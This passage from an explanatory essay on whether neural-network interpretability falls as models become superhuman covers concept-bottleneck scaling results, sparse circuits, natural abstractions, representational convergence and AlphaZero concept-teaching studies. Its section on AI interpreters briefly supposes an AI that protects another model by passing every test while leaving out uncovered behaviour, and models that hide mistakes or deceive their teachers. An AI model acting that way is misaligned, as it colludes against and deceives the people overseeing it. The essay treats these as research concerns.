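They tracked four measures. The concept loss is the error the model makes in predicting which labels apply to a passage. The independence loss captures how much the known and unknown parts vary together, which they shouldn't do if each part holds different information. Concept contribution is the share of a word's score that does not come from the leftover:

contribution = (|known| + |unknown|) / (|known| + |unknown| + |leftover|)

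Here each term is that part's contribution to the score, ignoring its sign. For the fourth measure, concept alignment, an AI judge rates from 1 to 5 how well the words that a labelled concept promotes most match the concept's label and description.

The researchers trained models of various sizes, from about 10 million parameters up, and fitted a curve to each measure m:

m = e ± A × C^(−β)

C is the training compute, e is the value that the measure approaches as compute grows, and A and β set how far from e the measure starts and how quickly it approaches e. All four measures improved both in models that predict the next word and in models that fill in masked words. The fits accounted for 49% to 75% of the variation, compared with 62% to 94% for fits that treated the number of parameters and the amount of text separately.

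These separate fits show that size and data have different effects. Guide Labs' *Interpretability Has Scaling Laws* (2026), a post about the results, reports that larger models detected concepts more accurately and kept the known and unknown parts further apart. How well the models matched the labels depended mostly on the amount of text. The company suggests that a bigger model has more room to encode a concept, while more data clarifies what the concept means. Similarly, in the image and game-playing networks, the diversity of the training data seemed to matter as much as capacity.

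Madsen and colleagues then used the small models to predict the measures for Steerling-8B:

| Measure | Predicted from compute | Predicted from size and text | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concept loss (lower is better) | 0.002 | 0.002 | 0.002 |
| Independence loss (lower is better) | 2.16 | 0.62 | 1.55 |
| Concept contribution (at most 1) | 0.915 | 0.844 | 0.876 |
| Concept alignment (1 to 5) | 3.87 | 3.97 | 3.77 |

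Three of the predictions were close. The agreement on concept loss is less impressive than it looks, because the loss is averaged over 33,000 concepts, nearly all of them absent from any one passage, so it is tiny for any reasonable model. Guide Labs stresses that Steerling-8B did better on the independence loss than the compute-only fit predicted. But it did much worse than predicted by the other fit, which explained the small models better.

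The formula can level off but can't reverse direction, so fitting it could never reveal a peak like the one in Olah's curve. The fits also don't establish where improvement stops. For concept alignment in the type of model that includes Steerling-8B, the compute-only fit levels off at 3.9 out of 5, while the other fit rises to 5.

A high concept contribution doesn't guarantee that people can understand the model, because the measure counts the unknown part as well as the known part. Suppose the known part adds 3 points to a word's score, the unknown part 1 and the leftover 0.5. The contribution is then about 0.89. If the known part instead adds 0.5 and the unknown part 3.5, with the same leftover, the contribution is still about 0.89, although most of the prediction comes from concepts without labels. A superhuman model could therefore score highly while routing its alien concepts through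 the unknown part.

The module also explains only the last step of the computation. It shows which concepts led to a word but not how earlier layers detected those concepts. The module accounts for about 4% of the parameters in Steerling-8B but about 89% in the smallest models, because the concept library stays the same size while the rest of the model shrinks. The smallest models therefore have very little capacity for using their enormous library. Some of the improvement with size may come from the rest of the model growing relative to the library.

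Guide Labs sells models of this kind, so it has an interest in the conclusion that interpretability improves with scale, but it has published enough detail for others to check the work. The loss of capability seems modest. Steerling-8B came within about 10% of the average benchmark performance of similar-sized models that used 2 to 16 times as much training compute. But the training imposed the labelled concepts, and Guide Labs attributes its results to this new training method. Olah's hypothesis is instead that networks learn human concepts without being trained to.

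OpenAI tried a less directive approach in November 2025, without supplying any concepts. Its researchers trained small transformers with most weights fixed at zero, so that each neuron connected to only a few others. After training, they chose simple tasks, such as closing a quotation in code with the right type of quotation mark, and deleted everything in the model that a task didn't need.

The remaining circuits were often small enough to read. In the quotation example, the model detects an opening quotation mark and records whether it is single or double. At the end of the quotation, an attention head copies that type from the opening mark. Across the tasks, the remaining circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models with a similar prediction error.

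This is closer to a test of Olah's idea, because the models found the readable concepts without labels. It also shows that capability doesn't determine interpretability, since two models that predict text about equally well can differ greatly in how easy they are to read. For a model of a given size, removing more connections made the circuits simpler and the model less capable. Larger models could be more capable at the same level of readability, or more readable at the same level of capability.

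This is a rise of sorts, but over a short range. The researchers found it hard to keep the models readable beyond a few tens of millions of non-zero weights, which is fewer than the smallest GPT-2 has. Training them also takes far more compute than training an equally capable ordinary model.

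## Why superhuman models might use concepts people lack

Few of the networks tested so far clearly exceed human ability, so the experiments can't settle what happens past the peak. The main case for expecting interpretability to decline is an argument about why people have the concepts they do.

Human concepts suit human senses, memory and goals. People can keep only a few things in mind at once, learn most categories from a handful of examples, and have to explain them to each other in words. A category that takes thirty measurements to apply is nearly useless to people, even if it predicts very well. A system with more memory and faster computation can apply it easily, and training will tend to lead the system to use such categories if they reduce its errors.

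Suppose doctors call a patient high-risk when two particular readings are raised. A model given thirty readings might learn that the risk jumps once any eighteen are raised. This category is sharply defined and easy to state in one sentence. But two patients in it may have only six raised readings in common, so a doctor looking through examples would probably see no resemblance. Olah expected models on the downward slope of the inverted U to use concepts like this.

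Models could also learn concepts people lack because they have different senses. *Xeno-Interpretability* (Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an electronic nose, which records how an array of gas sensors responds over time. A network trained on those recordings may learn stable distinctions that have no everyday name. But people can have a concept without having a word for it. Russian requires its speakers to distinguish lighter from darker blue, and English speakers can see the difference even though English has one word for both.

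Whether a model uses human concepts also depends on what it learns from. Language models learn mostly from text that people wrote, and developers then adjust them to suit people's preferences, so human categories should be prominent in them. Models that learn from one another are under less pressure to use these categories. Pierucci and colleagues cite experiments in which jointly trained agents developed codes that worked almost perfectly but people could hardly interpret. In another experiment, agents that began with human language drifted away from it once training rewarded only success at the task. If this argument is right, interpretability should decline sooner in systems that learn by playing games or cooperating with each other than in systems that imitate human writing.

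### Unfamiliar concepts and unlearnable ones

The claim that a model has alien concepts can mean that people lack those concepts today, or that people could never learn them. Neither implies that the model depends on those concepts. Each of these three claims needs its own evidence.

In *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) focus mainly on concepts that people don't have yet. They call the set of machine concepts M and the set of human concepts H, so M − H contains the concepts only machines have. Their example is move 37 in the second game of the 2016 match between the Go program AlphaGo and the champion Lee Sedol. The move surprised experts, and AlphaGo won the game. Hewitt and colleagues suppose that AlphaGo chose the move because of a general pattern on the board that people had not thought of and still have not worked out.

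Hewitt and colleagues expect that even concepts people and models seem to share will turn out to differ. In 2017, OpenAI described a unit in a language model that tracked whether a text was positive or negative, and called it a sentiment neuron. Hewitt and colleagues would give it a new name, such as "sentiment" with a small M attached, to remind researchers that the unit probably differs from the human idea of sentiment in ways nobody has examined.

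Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, consider the possibility that people could never learn some concepts. They also start from a machine's concepts and a person's, but they call a machine concept "alien" only if no amount of effort, translation or explanation could make it understandable to people. By their definition, the eighteen-readings rule isn't alien, because a doctor could learn it in a minute.

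Ayonrinde and Jaburi then state a conjecture, the principle of explanatory optimism. In its strong form, people with plenty of time, good explanations and aids to memory can understand everything that is important for the behaviour of an intelligence within a certain class. In the weak form, they can understand most of it. Ayonrinde and Jaburi think interpretability research depends on at least the weak form, but they offer no argument that it is true, and they leave the definition of the class to later work. They model the idea on the fact that any general-purpose computer can simulate any other.

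That comparison gives the principle less support than it seems to. A person with pencil and paper can carry out every step of a neural network's computation. For a model with 8 billion parameters, each word or piece of a word takes around 16 billion additions and multiplications, which is about 500 years of work at one per second. The person would then have the model's answer but no idea why the model gave it. The principle requires an explanation short enough for people to follow, and being able to simulate a machine doesn't guarantee that there is one.

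It is also hard to show that people can't learn a concept. Researchers can prove that a concept is learnable by teaching it to someone, but if the teaching fails, the explanation may have been bad or the pupil may have needed more preparation.

Researchers can more easily test whether a model relies on a concept. Ayonrinde and Jaburi adopt the criterion that a pattern of activity represents something only if the model uses it, so removing that information should make the model worse at the relevant task. If researchers removed everything they couldn't name and the model kept its superhuman skill, the unfamiliar concepts would hardly matter. The decline in interpretability that Olah describes therefore requires strong models to rely on unfamiliar concepts, but it would be permanent only if people could never learn some of those concepts.

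### What counting can prove

Pierucci and colleagues argue mathematically that a network has room for distinctions nobody can describe. In their notation, M is the set of distinctions a model represents and uses, H is the part of M that people can adequately relate to their own concepts, and X is the rest, so M = H ∪ X. They call the members of X xeno-representations, from the Greek for "strange" or "foreign".

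A network's internal state at one point in its computation is a list of numbers. A property is any way of dividing the possible states into those that have it and those that don't. For example, one property might be that the model is representing Paris. If the numbers can take any value on a continuous scale, there are infinitely many states. Georg Cantor proved that an infinite set has more subsets than members, so there are too many properties to put in a list, even an endless one. Descriptions are finite strings of symbols, which can all be put in an endless list by starting with the shortest. So most properties have no description in words, mathematics or computer code.

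Real computers store numbers with limited precision, so a real network has a finite number of states, N, and 2 to the power of N properties. Each property can be described, if only by listing the states that have it, but the description may be very long. For example, a network of ten units that can each be on or off has 1,024 states and therefore about 10³⁰⁸ properties. An alphabet of thirty symbols allows only about 10¹⁴⁸ descriptions of a hundred characters, so almost every property of this tiny network needs a longer description.

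None of this shows that any trained network contains an alien concept. A thermostat with a continuous temperature reading also has more properties than anyone can list, but it uses only whether the room is colder than the setting. Nearly all the properties in the count are arbitrary groupings that no network would use. Pierucci and colleagues accept this. They require a representation to be stable and to play a part in the model's computation, and they treat the existence of xeno-representations as a question for experiments.

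The infinite version has a further weakness. Any property that a real network computes has a finite description, made up of the network's weights and the code that reads the property off. So no network can use a property that has no description. Counting can't determine whether the properties that networks do use have descriptions short enough for a person.

### Finding a concept without knowing what it means

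More usefully, *Xeno-Interpretability* distinguishes between locating a representation and saying what it means. Researchers might reliably find a pattern of activity, measure when it occurs, and change the model's behaviour by strengthening or suppressing it, without being able to put the pattern into words. Pierucci and colleagues propose looking for patterns like this, which should appear consistently across a defined set of inputs and have specific, repeatable effects when changed. Attempts to label them should give weak or conflicting answers.

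They illustrate this with an imaginary feature that responds to a deceptive promise in a conversation, a musical phrase that seems about to end but doesn't, and an exception that changes the meaning of a legal rule. A person might label it "overturned expectations", but that label may only approximate a more precise relation the model is using. All their examples are hypothetical, and they don't report having found a xeno-representation.

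Their criteria would also pick out things that aren't alien. The InceptionV1 unit that responds to cat faces, car fronts and cat legs would meet them if altering it had consistent effects, but superposition is a more ordinary explanation. A search for alien concepts therefore has to rule out superposition first. Even then, an unlabelled feature might be a confused concept rather than an alien one. A short, accurate rule for when the feature activates would be good evidence that it is crisp, but researchers who found one would usually understand the feature too.

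Pierucci and colleagues also ask why interpretability research keeps finding familiar concepts when networks have room for so many others. They compare this to the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why people see no sign of extraterrestrial life in so large a universe. They answer that researchers mostly look for concepts they already know. Probes can detect only those concepts. Sparse autoencoders find features without labels, but researchers usually judge those features by whether people can name them. The shortage of unfamiliar concepts in the literature is therefore only weak evidence that models lack them, though it doesn't suggest that models have them either.

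### The case for shared concepts

The argument for a decline assumes that the world can be divided up in many good ways. In *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* (2021), independent alignment researcher John Wentworth proposes that it mostly can't. Wentworth starts by observing that very little of a physical system's detail affects anything far away. A gear consists of an enormous number of moving atoms, but its angle of rotation is enough to predict the rest of the gearbox. In a box of gas, collisions between molecules quickly scramble everything about their positions and speeds except a few conserved quantities, so someone outside the box needs to know only the total energy, the number of molecules and the volume.

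The hypothesis is that most physical systems have such short summaries, that these summaries are the concepts people use every day, and that a wide variety of minds and machines will learn roughly the same ones. If all three claims hold even for superhuman systems, interpretability should level off past human level instead of falling, because a stronger model would have no better concepts to learn.

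The part about human concepts matters most for Olah's curve. A very capable model could learn exactly the summaries that exist in the world, while people have learned only some of them. Nobody had the modern concept of energy before the nineteenth century, although it already applied to every box of gas. What counts as "far away" also depends on what a system can measure and do. A gear's angle is all that affects the next gear, but a machine that monitors sound for early signs of a crack needs other variables.

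In a comment on *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*, one reader distinguished the idea that the world has useful abstractions from the idea that it has unique ones. Success in science supports the first idea, but the reader thought that competing schools within a science count against the second. A model's concepts would have to be the same as ours only if the useful abstractions were unique. Chan, Lang and Jenner (2023), in *Natural Abstractions*, similarly separate the claim that many systems learn similar abstractions from Wentworth's mathematical account of them. Evidence that models resemble each other could support the general claim without confirming Wentworth's account.

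The best-known evidence of that kind comes from *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024), in which Huh, Cheung and colleagues propose that networks trained on different data and for different purposes are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. The name refers to Plato's allegory of the cave, in which prisoners see only the shadows that objects cast on a wall. On this view, pictures and sentences are like those shadows, and a good enough model of either should learn to represent the same underlying world.

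"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" compared vision models with language models using 1,024 captioned pictures from Wikipedia. For each picture, it listed the ten other pictures whose internal representations in the vision model were nearest. It did the same for each caption in the language model, then counted how many items the two lists shared. Lists from unrelated models would share about 1% of their items by chance. The better a language model was at predicting text, the more its lists agreed with those of the vision models. In a separate comparison of 78 vision models, those that did well on more tasks also had more similar representations.

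Huh and colleagues suggest that fewer representations work for many tasks than for a few, so general-purpose models have less room to differ. They also argue that larger models are more likely to be able to represent the best solution, while smaller ones reach different approximations of it. They sum this up by adapting Tolstoy: "all strong models are alike, each weak model is weak in its own way." This fits the left side of Olah's curve well, since the concepts there could be confused in many different ways.

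### How much convergence is left after correction

Some of the convergence came from the way researchers measured it. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) identified two ways larger models can look more alike even when they have nothing in common. Wider models get higher scores by chance on some measures, because unrelated data are bound to match somewhat when there are many dimensions and few examples. Deeper models score higher because researchers usually compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best match. Comparing a 12-layer model with a 24-layer model gives 288 chances at a good match, while comparing a 32-layer model with a 40-layer model gives 1,280.

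Their correction is to shuffle the pairs, so that each picture goes with the wrong caption, and repeat the whole analysis many times. This shows how high the score can get when there is no real relationship. They take a threshold that shuffled data rarely exceed, and rescale:

corrected score = (observed score − threshold) / (maximum score − threshold)

A score below the threshold counts as zero. With a threshold of 0.4 and a maximum of 1, an observed score of 0.5 gives a corrected score of about 0.17.

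Gröger and colleagues applied this correction to 204 pairs of vision and language models. CKA, a common measure, compares the whole pattern of similarities among the inputs. The correlation between its scores and the language model's capability fell from 0.86 to 0.45 after the correction. For the measure based on nearest neighbours, the correlation stayed at about 0.85. They conclude that models are becoming more alike in which inputs they represent as close to each other, but not in how far apart they represent them. They call this the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis and say it "refines rather than refutes" the Platonic one.

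Later work has also questioned the correction. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, found that correcting the best match over all layers can remove a trend. In one family of language models, LLaMA-1, the correction changed the correlation with model size from 0.68 to −0.85. When they compared fixed layers, in the middle or at the end of the network, the trend kept its direction after correction. They consider it an open question whether models converge on the overall pattern.

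The overlap between models' neighbour lists also depends on the number of inputs. In a study that Shi and colleagues discuss, the overlap collapsed as the collection grew, which they attribute at least partly to the lists covering shorter distances. In a thousand pictures, the ten nearest to a photograph of a spaniel might include other dogs. In a million, they might all be spaniels in similar poses, and two models' lists are much less likely to match at that level of detail. Models might therefore have similar broad categories but different fine ones.

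*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) reported agreement between models over larger distances, based on comparing the shortest set of links that joins all the inputs into one network. But Shi and colleagues found that about 88% of the links two models shared joined an input to its nearest neighbour, so the measure mostly repeated the evidence about neighbours.

The cause of the convergence is also somewhat uncertain. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) compared language models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters and found that untrained models were more alike (0.864 on CKA) than trained ones (0.612). Similar designs evidently account for some of the resemblance. The trained models resembled each other mainly in how they processed their input, and most strongly on hard problems where their reasoning failed.

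### Why people might not share what models share

Even if strong models do converge, people might find them hard to interpret, because measures of convergence compare which inputs the models group together, not why. Two models could place the same ten photographs close together without anyone being able to say what the photographs have in common. Pierucci and colleagues point out that independently trained systems could arrive at the same distinction even if no human concept corresponds to it.

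The grouping doesn't determine the meaning either. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) relates this to what philosophers call the disjunction problem. If an internal state occurs when a horse is present, and also when a cow is present at dusk, it might represent horses and sometimes be wrong, or it might correctly represent "horse or cow at dusk". The state correlates with the same animals in both cases, so finding it in two models doesn't help decide which it represents.

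*The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) separates several claims that discussions of convergence tend to combine. Models may share structure without that shared structure growing, and it may grow without accurately representing the world. That people can understand this structure is a further claim, which needs evidence comparing models with people. Huh and colleagues cite research finding that networks' representations resemble brain activity and that networks often judge visual similarity as people do. This is better evidence that models and people share concepts than agreement between models is, but it mostly concerns perception, which people are very good at.

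The language models in these comparisons, such as BLOOM and the first LLaMA, were also far from superhuman at most tasks. The captioned Wikipedia pictures used in the comparisons mostly show things that people already have names for. Convergence among such models matches the rising part of Olah's curve, but it can't show whether the trend continues as models grow more capable.

Huh and colleagues' explanation for convergence could even support the prediction that interpretability will decline. If small models miss the best representation because they lack capacity, people might miss it for the same reason. Strong models would then converge with one another on concepts that people don't have. Huh and colleagues add that differences in what the senses convey may limit convergence, since touch can convey an object's shape but not its colour.

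Hewitt and colleagues similarly argue that larger models will not automatically come to share our concepts. They grant that the gap between our concepts and the models' may have narrowed as machines approached human performance, but expect it to widen as machines surpass it. This is essentially Olah's curve, and it is based on the same reasoning about superhuman ability, not on measurements.

### If an AI does the interpreting

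In *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety*, Hubinger attributed the decline in interpretability to having a human overseer. He thought interpretability might keep rising, or at least plateau at a high level, if AI systems extended the overseer's abilities.

This is compatible with Olah's curve because it changes who does the interpreting. Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue that the best explanation of a model always depends on the concepts the interpreter already has and what they want to do with it. Interpretability could therefore fall for an unaided person while staying level for someone with AI assistance.

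An AI interpreter could remove some of the difficulty. It could test thousands of possible rules against the model that uses thirty readings, find that the number eighteen matters, and tell the doctor in one sentence. In this case the concept is hard to find but easy to understand, so the doctor loses nothing by leaving the search to a machine.

The AI can learn to recognise a concept even if the concept has no short human description. It could predict when the concept will be active and report what happens when someone suppresses it. A person might learn that a certain pattern makes a model more likely to hide its mistakes, without learning what the pattern represents. That may be enough for an auditor, who mainly wants to stop the model from hiding mistakes, but it would fall short of the goal of microscope AI, which is to learn what the model knows.

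The person also has to decide whether to believe the report, and one way to test it is to check the interpreter's predictions. If the interpreter predicts that suppressing a feature will stop the model from hiding mistakes, someone can suppress the feature and see whether it does. Such tests catch many errors, but only in situations that somebody thought to try. An interpreter that was protecting the other model could answer every test correctly and leave out whatever the tests didn't cover. A second AI can help check the first only if the two don't share the same blind spots or goals.

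People can trust a mathematical proof they can't follow if a computer can check it, as long as they understand the statement it proves and trust the checking program. In September 2026, for example, OpenAI used around ten thousand AI agents to solve the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, and published a version of the proof that a computer can check. Interpretability has no equivalent for most of its questions, because nobody knows how to state a claim like "this model is not deceiving us" precisely enough for a program to check.

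Some understanding has to stay with people. *Automation Without Understanding* (2026) lists what someone must be able to ask when a system gives advice with serious consequences: what it optimised, what evidence it omitted, how it might still fail, and whether it answered the question people asked. An AI interpreter can help answer these questions, but a person has to be able to ask them and recognise a bad answer.

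There is also a limit on explanations that has nothing to do with alien concepts. Suzuki and Wang (2026), in *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI*, proved that an AI system cannot perform well in a complex environment and also have an explanation that is both short and completely faithful to its behaviour. Ignoring small terms, their result is:

model's average surprise at the right output + length of a complete explanation ≥ average complexity of the right output

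Here the complexity of an output is the length of the shortest program that produces it from the input. Suppose this length averages 10 million bits, and the model is good enough to leave only 2 million bits of surprise. A complete explanation then needs at least about 8 million bits, or a million characters, roughly the length of two novels.

The theorem applies whether a person or an AI writes the explanation, so an AI that reports to people must either leave things out or write at great length. For a chatbot whose replies are a few hundred words, the explanation only has to be about as long as a reply, because the complexity of an output can't be much greater than its length. The theorem requires longer explanations for systems that produce images or long programs. Suzuki and Wang recommend explaining only the parts of a system's behaviour that matter for a given purpose, but someone still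 has to decide which parts those are.

### Learning the model's concepts

The gap would also shrink if people learned from the models. Hewitt and colleagues propose inventing new words for machine concepts, so that people can refer to them briefly and combine them with ordinary language. In a simple version, they added a word to a language model's vocabulary and trained only the numbers that represent it. One new word controlled the length of the model's answers, and another made the answers more varied. A third captured what the model itself treats as a good answer, which people could then study by using the word in instructions and reading the results.

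Most of this experiment taught the model human concepts, namely length and variety. Only the word for a good answer conveyed a concept from the model to people. People also need more than a new word to understand a concept. Hewitt and colleagues say that the concept has to be close enough to what the learner already knows, an idea they take from the psychologist Lev Vygotsky. They cite a study in which top chess grandmasters learned concepts from AlphaZero, a superhuman program, and suggest that champions were well suited to this because they were already near the frontier of chess knowledge.

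Kim, Hewitt and colleagues (2025), in *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability*, want the model to teach people. Over many turns of conversation, it would track what a person knows and finds confusing, and choose explanations to suit. They imagine a chess program that detects that a player understands sacrifices but struggles with complex positions. It introduces a concept called "super_chess_37", sets puzzles that use it, and answers questions until the player can apply it.

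This depends on the model teaching willingly and honestly. Kim and colleagues concede that the approach may be unsuitable for models that might deceive, and that it may miss important behaviour because a conversation doesn't examine a model systematically. They suggest that researchers could question a model while altering its internal activity, as surgeons talk to patients during some brain operations. A deceptive model would then have to keep its explanations consistent with changes that researchers can see. The method is also hard to evaluate, because each pupil takes the conversation in a different direction and may not be able to tell whether what a superhuman model teaches is correct.

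Teaching also takes time. If one in a thousand of the 16 million features in OpenAI's GPT-4 dictionary were unfamiliar but learnable, and each took an hour to learn, a person would need 16,000 hours to learn them all, or about eight years of full-time work. A team could divide the concepts among its members, but then nobody would understand how all the concepts work together. Teaching is more practical if a model's superhuman ability depends on a few dozen unfamiliar concepts rather than thousands.

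## What superhuman chess networks show

Chess programs have been beating the best human players since the late 1990s, so chess is one of the few fields where researchers can study systems that are clearly past human level. It also has a good measure of capability, the Elo rating. The gap between two players' ratings predicts how a match will go:

expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(−gap/400))

A player rated 75 points above an opponent should take about 61% of the points, and one rated 400 points above should take about 91%.

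Over centuries, chess players have named the features of a position that matter, and programmers have turned many of these concepts into exact formulas. Stockfish 8, a strong conventional program, has separate functions for material (the value of each side's pieces), mobility, threats and king safety. Researchers can therefore score any position on these human concepts without asking people to label it.

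AlphaZero, a program from Google DeepMind, has a further advantage as a test case. It learned chess entirely by playing against itself, so any human concepts it has must come from the game. Image classifiers learn categories that people chose, and language models learn from text that people wrote, so both may have copied the human concepts they contain.

AlphaZero showed its superhuman strength using a neural network and a search procedure together. For a given position, the network gives each possible move a probability and estimates who will win. The search uses the network to explore many possible continuations before the program moves. Some of AlphaZero's superhuman strength may therefore come from calculation rather than better concepts.

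### Human concepts in AlphaZero

McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022), in *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, searched the network, without the search procedure, for human concepts. They took positions from 100,000 human games and calculated the value of each concept in each position, using Stockfish 8's functions and 116 concepts they had programmed themselves. They then trained probes on each of the network's 20 main layers, at many stages of its training. Each probe was a weighted sum of the activity of a layer's units, with a penalty for using many of them. For concepts that take a range of values, the researchers scored the probes on new positions:

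r² = 1 − (sum of the probe's squared errors) / (sum of the squared differences from the concept's average)

A perfect probe has an r² of 1, and one that always guesses the average has an r² of 0. Suppose king safety typically differs from its average by 2 points and the probe is typically wrong by 1 point. Then r² is 1 − 1²/2², or 0.75.

Most concepts were hard to read at the start of training, and many became much easier to read from about 32,000 training steps. McGrath and colleagues reported in a 2021 preprint that, in networks trained for at least 64,000 steps, the probe for Stockfish's overall evaluation of a position scored above 0.75 after ten layers. The network's play was improving quickly over the same period. The version at 32,000 steps won all 100 of its games against the version at 16,000, and the version at 64,000 steps won 79 games against the one at 32,000 and lost one. The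 network also learned to value the pieces roughly as chess books do, although nobody had given it those values.

This is good evidence for part of the rise in Olah's curve. Familiar concepts became easier to find as the network got stronger, even though it had no human examples to copy. But the results are given by training step, not by rating, so they don't show when the network passed human level. Probe scores also don't show that the network used the information.

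Stockfish's material concept, however, became harder to read from AlphaZero's later layers after about 100,000 training steps. Stockfish's measure of threats also matched AlphaZero's representation more closely at first and then less closely as AlphaZero got stronger, which is a small inverted U for a single concept.

The fall is a small sign that AlphaZero diverged from one version of a human concept, but it doesn't show that an alien concept took its place. The network could have used the information in its middle layers and then discarded it, or stored it in a form that a weighted sum can't recover. McGrath and colleagues could still easily read a simple count of each side's pieces from every layer. The later layers no longer matched Stockfish 8's way of valuing those pieces, which includes adjustments for the position. AlphaZero was stronger than Stockfish 8, and a grandmaster might also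 disagree with Stockfish's formula.

In the preprint, the researchers looked at the positions where the probe for Stockfish's overall evaluation made its worst errors. In 12 of them the probe was too favourable to White, and in all 12 White could take Black's queen. Most of the disagreement came from positions halfway through an exchange of queens. Stockfish's search plays exchanges out before it applies the formula, so the formula doesn't need to account for them. AlphaZero's search may stop halfway, so its network has to account for the rest of the exchange. The disagreement probably arose because the two programs divide the work differently between evaluation and search, though it might have looked like an unfamiliar way of judging positions.

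Probes for human concepts couldn't have found an alien one. Most of the human concepts became no easier to read after about the tenth layer, so they explain little of what the second half of the network does. McGrath and colleagues also split the network's activity into recurring patterns without using human concepts, and most of the patterns in the later layers remain unexplained. Some could be alien concepts, and others routine steps in choosing a move.

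Separate training runs of AlphaZero appear to learn many of the same concepts but sometimes favor different moves. In one well-known opening, two of four runs strongly preferred one reply for Black, and the other two strongly preferred another. Many grandmasters consider the two replies equally good.

### Looking for concepts people don't have

*Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2025) describes a search for concepts that AlphaZero has and people lack. The researchers first compared two versions of AlphaZero, one rated 75 points above the other, and kept only the positions where the two preferred different moves. These differences probably came from something AlphaZero had learned late in training.

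For each position, the researchers took the line of play that AlphaZero's search preferred and compared it with lines that the search had considered and rejected. They assumed that a concept explained the choice, and that the concept corresponded to a direction in the network's activity. They looked for the simplest list of weights, v, that satisfied

v · (activity on the preferred line) ≥ v · (activity on the rejected line)

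at each step. Here the dot means multiplying each unit's activity by its weight and adding up the results. Suppose a layer has three units, with activity (2, 5, 1) on the preferred line and (2, 3, 4) on the rejected one. The weights (0, 1, 0) give 5 and 3, so they satisfy the condition using only one unit. The real layers have thousands of units, and the researchers compared the preferred line with several rejected ones that branched off at different moves, which made it less likely that a direction would fit by accident. They reversed the condition for plans that avoid something, such as losing a piece.

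They focused on two late layers where AlphaZero's games seemed to contain more information than human games. In one of these layers, activity varied in 8,269 independent directions across positions from AlphaZero's games and 7,857 across positions from grandmasters' games, although the positions themselves were about equally varied.

This produced many candidate concepts, including familiar ones and some that applied to only one position. The researchers first kept only those that another network could learn. For each candidate, they collected positions that illustrated it and looked for an earlier version of AlphaZero whose best move matched the final version's in fewer than 20% of them. They trained this earlier version, the student, on some of the positions and tested it on the rest. Students learned the moves faster from these positions than from random ones in AlphaZero's games. This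 stage removed 97.6% of the candidates.

The second filter was for novelty. The researchers tried to reconstruct each concept's direction from the main directions of activity in human games, and then from those in AlphaZero's games:

novelty = error using human games − error using AlphaZero's games

The researchers kept a concept only if its novelty was positive no matter how many directions they used, which removed a further 27.1%. About 17 of every 1,000 original candidates would pass both filters.

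The novelty score measures whether a concept shows up in AlphaZero's representations of positions people reach, which isn't quite the same as whether people understand the concept. A grandmaster might understand an idea well but rarely use it, because opponents avoid the positions where it works.

### Teaching the grandmasters

The researchers then tried to teach the surviving concepts to four of the world's best players. An earlier version of the paper, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), names them as Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave. Each player worked on three or four concepts, with about four puzzles per concept. They first tried the puzzles unaided, then studied AlphaZero's preferred lines for them, and finally tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. Nobody told them what the concepts were. An answer counted as correct if it matched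 AlphaZero's move.

| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

All four improved, and their combined score rose from 13 correct out of 52 (25%) to 24 out of 51 (47%). If we value an explanation by how much it improves people's predictions, AlphaZero's lines were worth about 22 percentage points.

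In one puzzle, a grandmaster moved a bishop straight to a natural square. AlphaZero first moved it further forward, provoking Black into advancing a pawn, and then retreated it to the square the grandmaster had chosen. The pawn's advance weakened the defences around Black's king, which several moves later allowed White to give up a queen for a knight and a bishop and still come out ahead. Without that weakness, the same sacrifice would have lost. After seeing AlphaZero's analysis, the grandmaster called the bishop move "clever". The grandmaster had solved none of the first four puzzles for the concept, but solved two of the four new ones.

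AlphaZero combined two familiar chess ideas, provoking a weakness and sacrificing a queen, in an unusual way. Schut and colleagues suggest that human players rely on rules of thumb about which ideas suit which positions, while AlphaZero applies the same ideas more freely. If that is typical, superhuman networks may be hard to follow partly because they use familiar concepts where people would not expect them.

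The researchers concede that it isn't obvious what the puzzles for this concept have in common, so a grandmaster may have learned to use the concept without anyone being able to say what it is. That may be enough to improve the grandmaster's chess, but someone auditing a network would want to know when the concept applies and what it leads the network to do.

Not every lesson worked. In puzzles on another concept, gaining space instead of winning back lost material, a grandmaster found AlphaZero's move in one puzzle before the lesson but rejected its move in a different puzzle afterwards. Across all 13 concepts, the players improved on eight, stayed level on three and got worse on two.

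### How much the chess lessons prove

Schut and colleagues describe the human study as preliminary and small. They report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a standard error of 0.12, which would make chance a very unlikely explanation. But the published counts seem to imply a larger error. Scores rose on eight concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two, for a net gain of 11 puzzles. If each concept counts as one observation, the standard error must be at least 0.3. In a simpler check that counts only the ten concepts where scores changed, chance would produce at least eight gains about 5% of the time. The result is encouraging but weaker than the reported error suggests.

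The study also had no control group of grandmasters who saw AlphaZero's analysis of unrelated positions, to test whether they improved just as much. The researchers made this comparison only with the student networks. The grandmasters might have improved simply because a few surprising solutions taught them to look for quiet, unnatural moves. The researchers acknowledge this possibility, though they think such experienced players are less susceptible to it. The second set of puzzles may also have been easier for some players, since each player faced only a few. However, the scores may understate what the grandmasters learned, because they often mentioned AlphaZero's move in their notes and then chose another.

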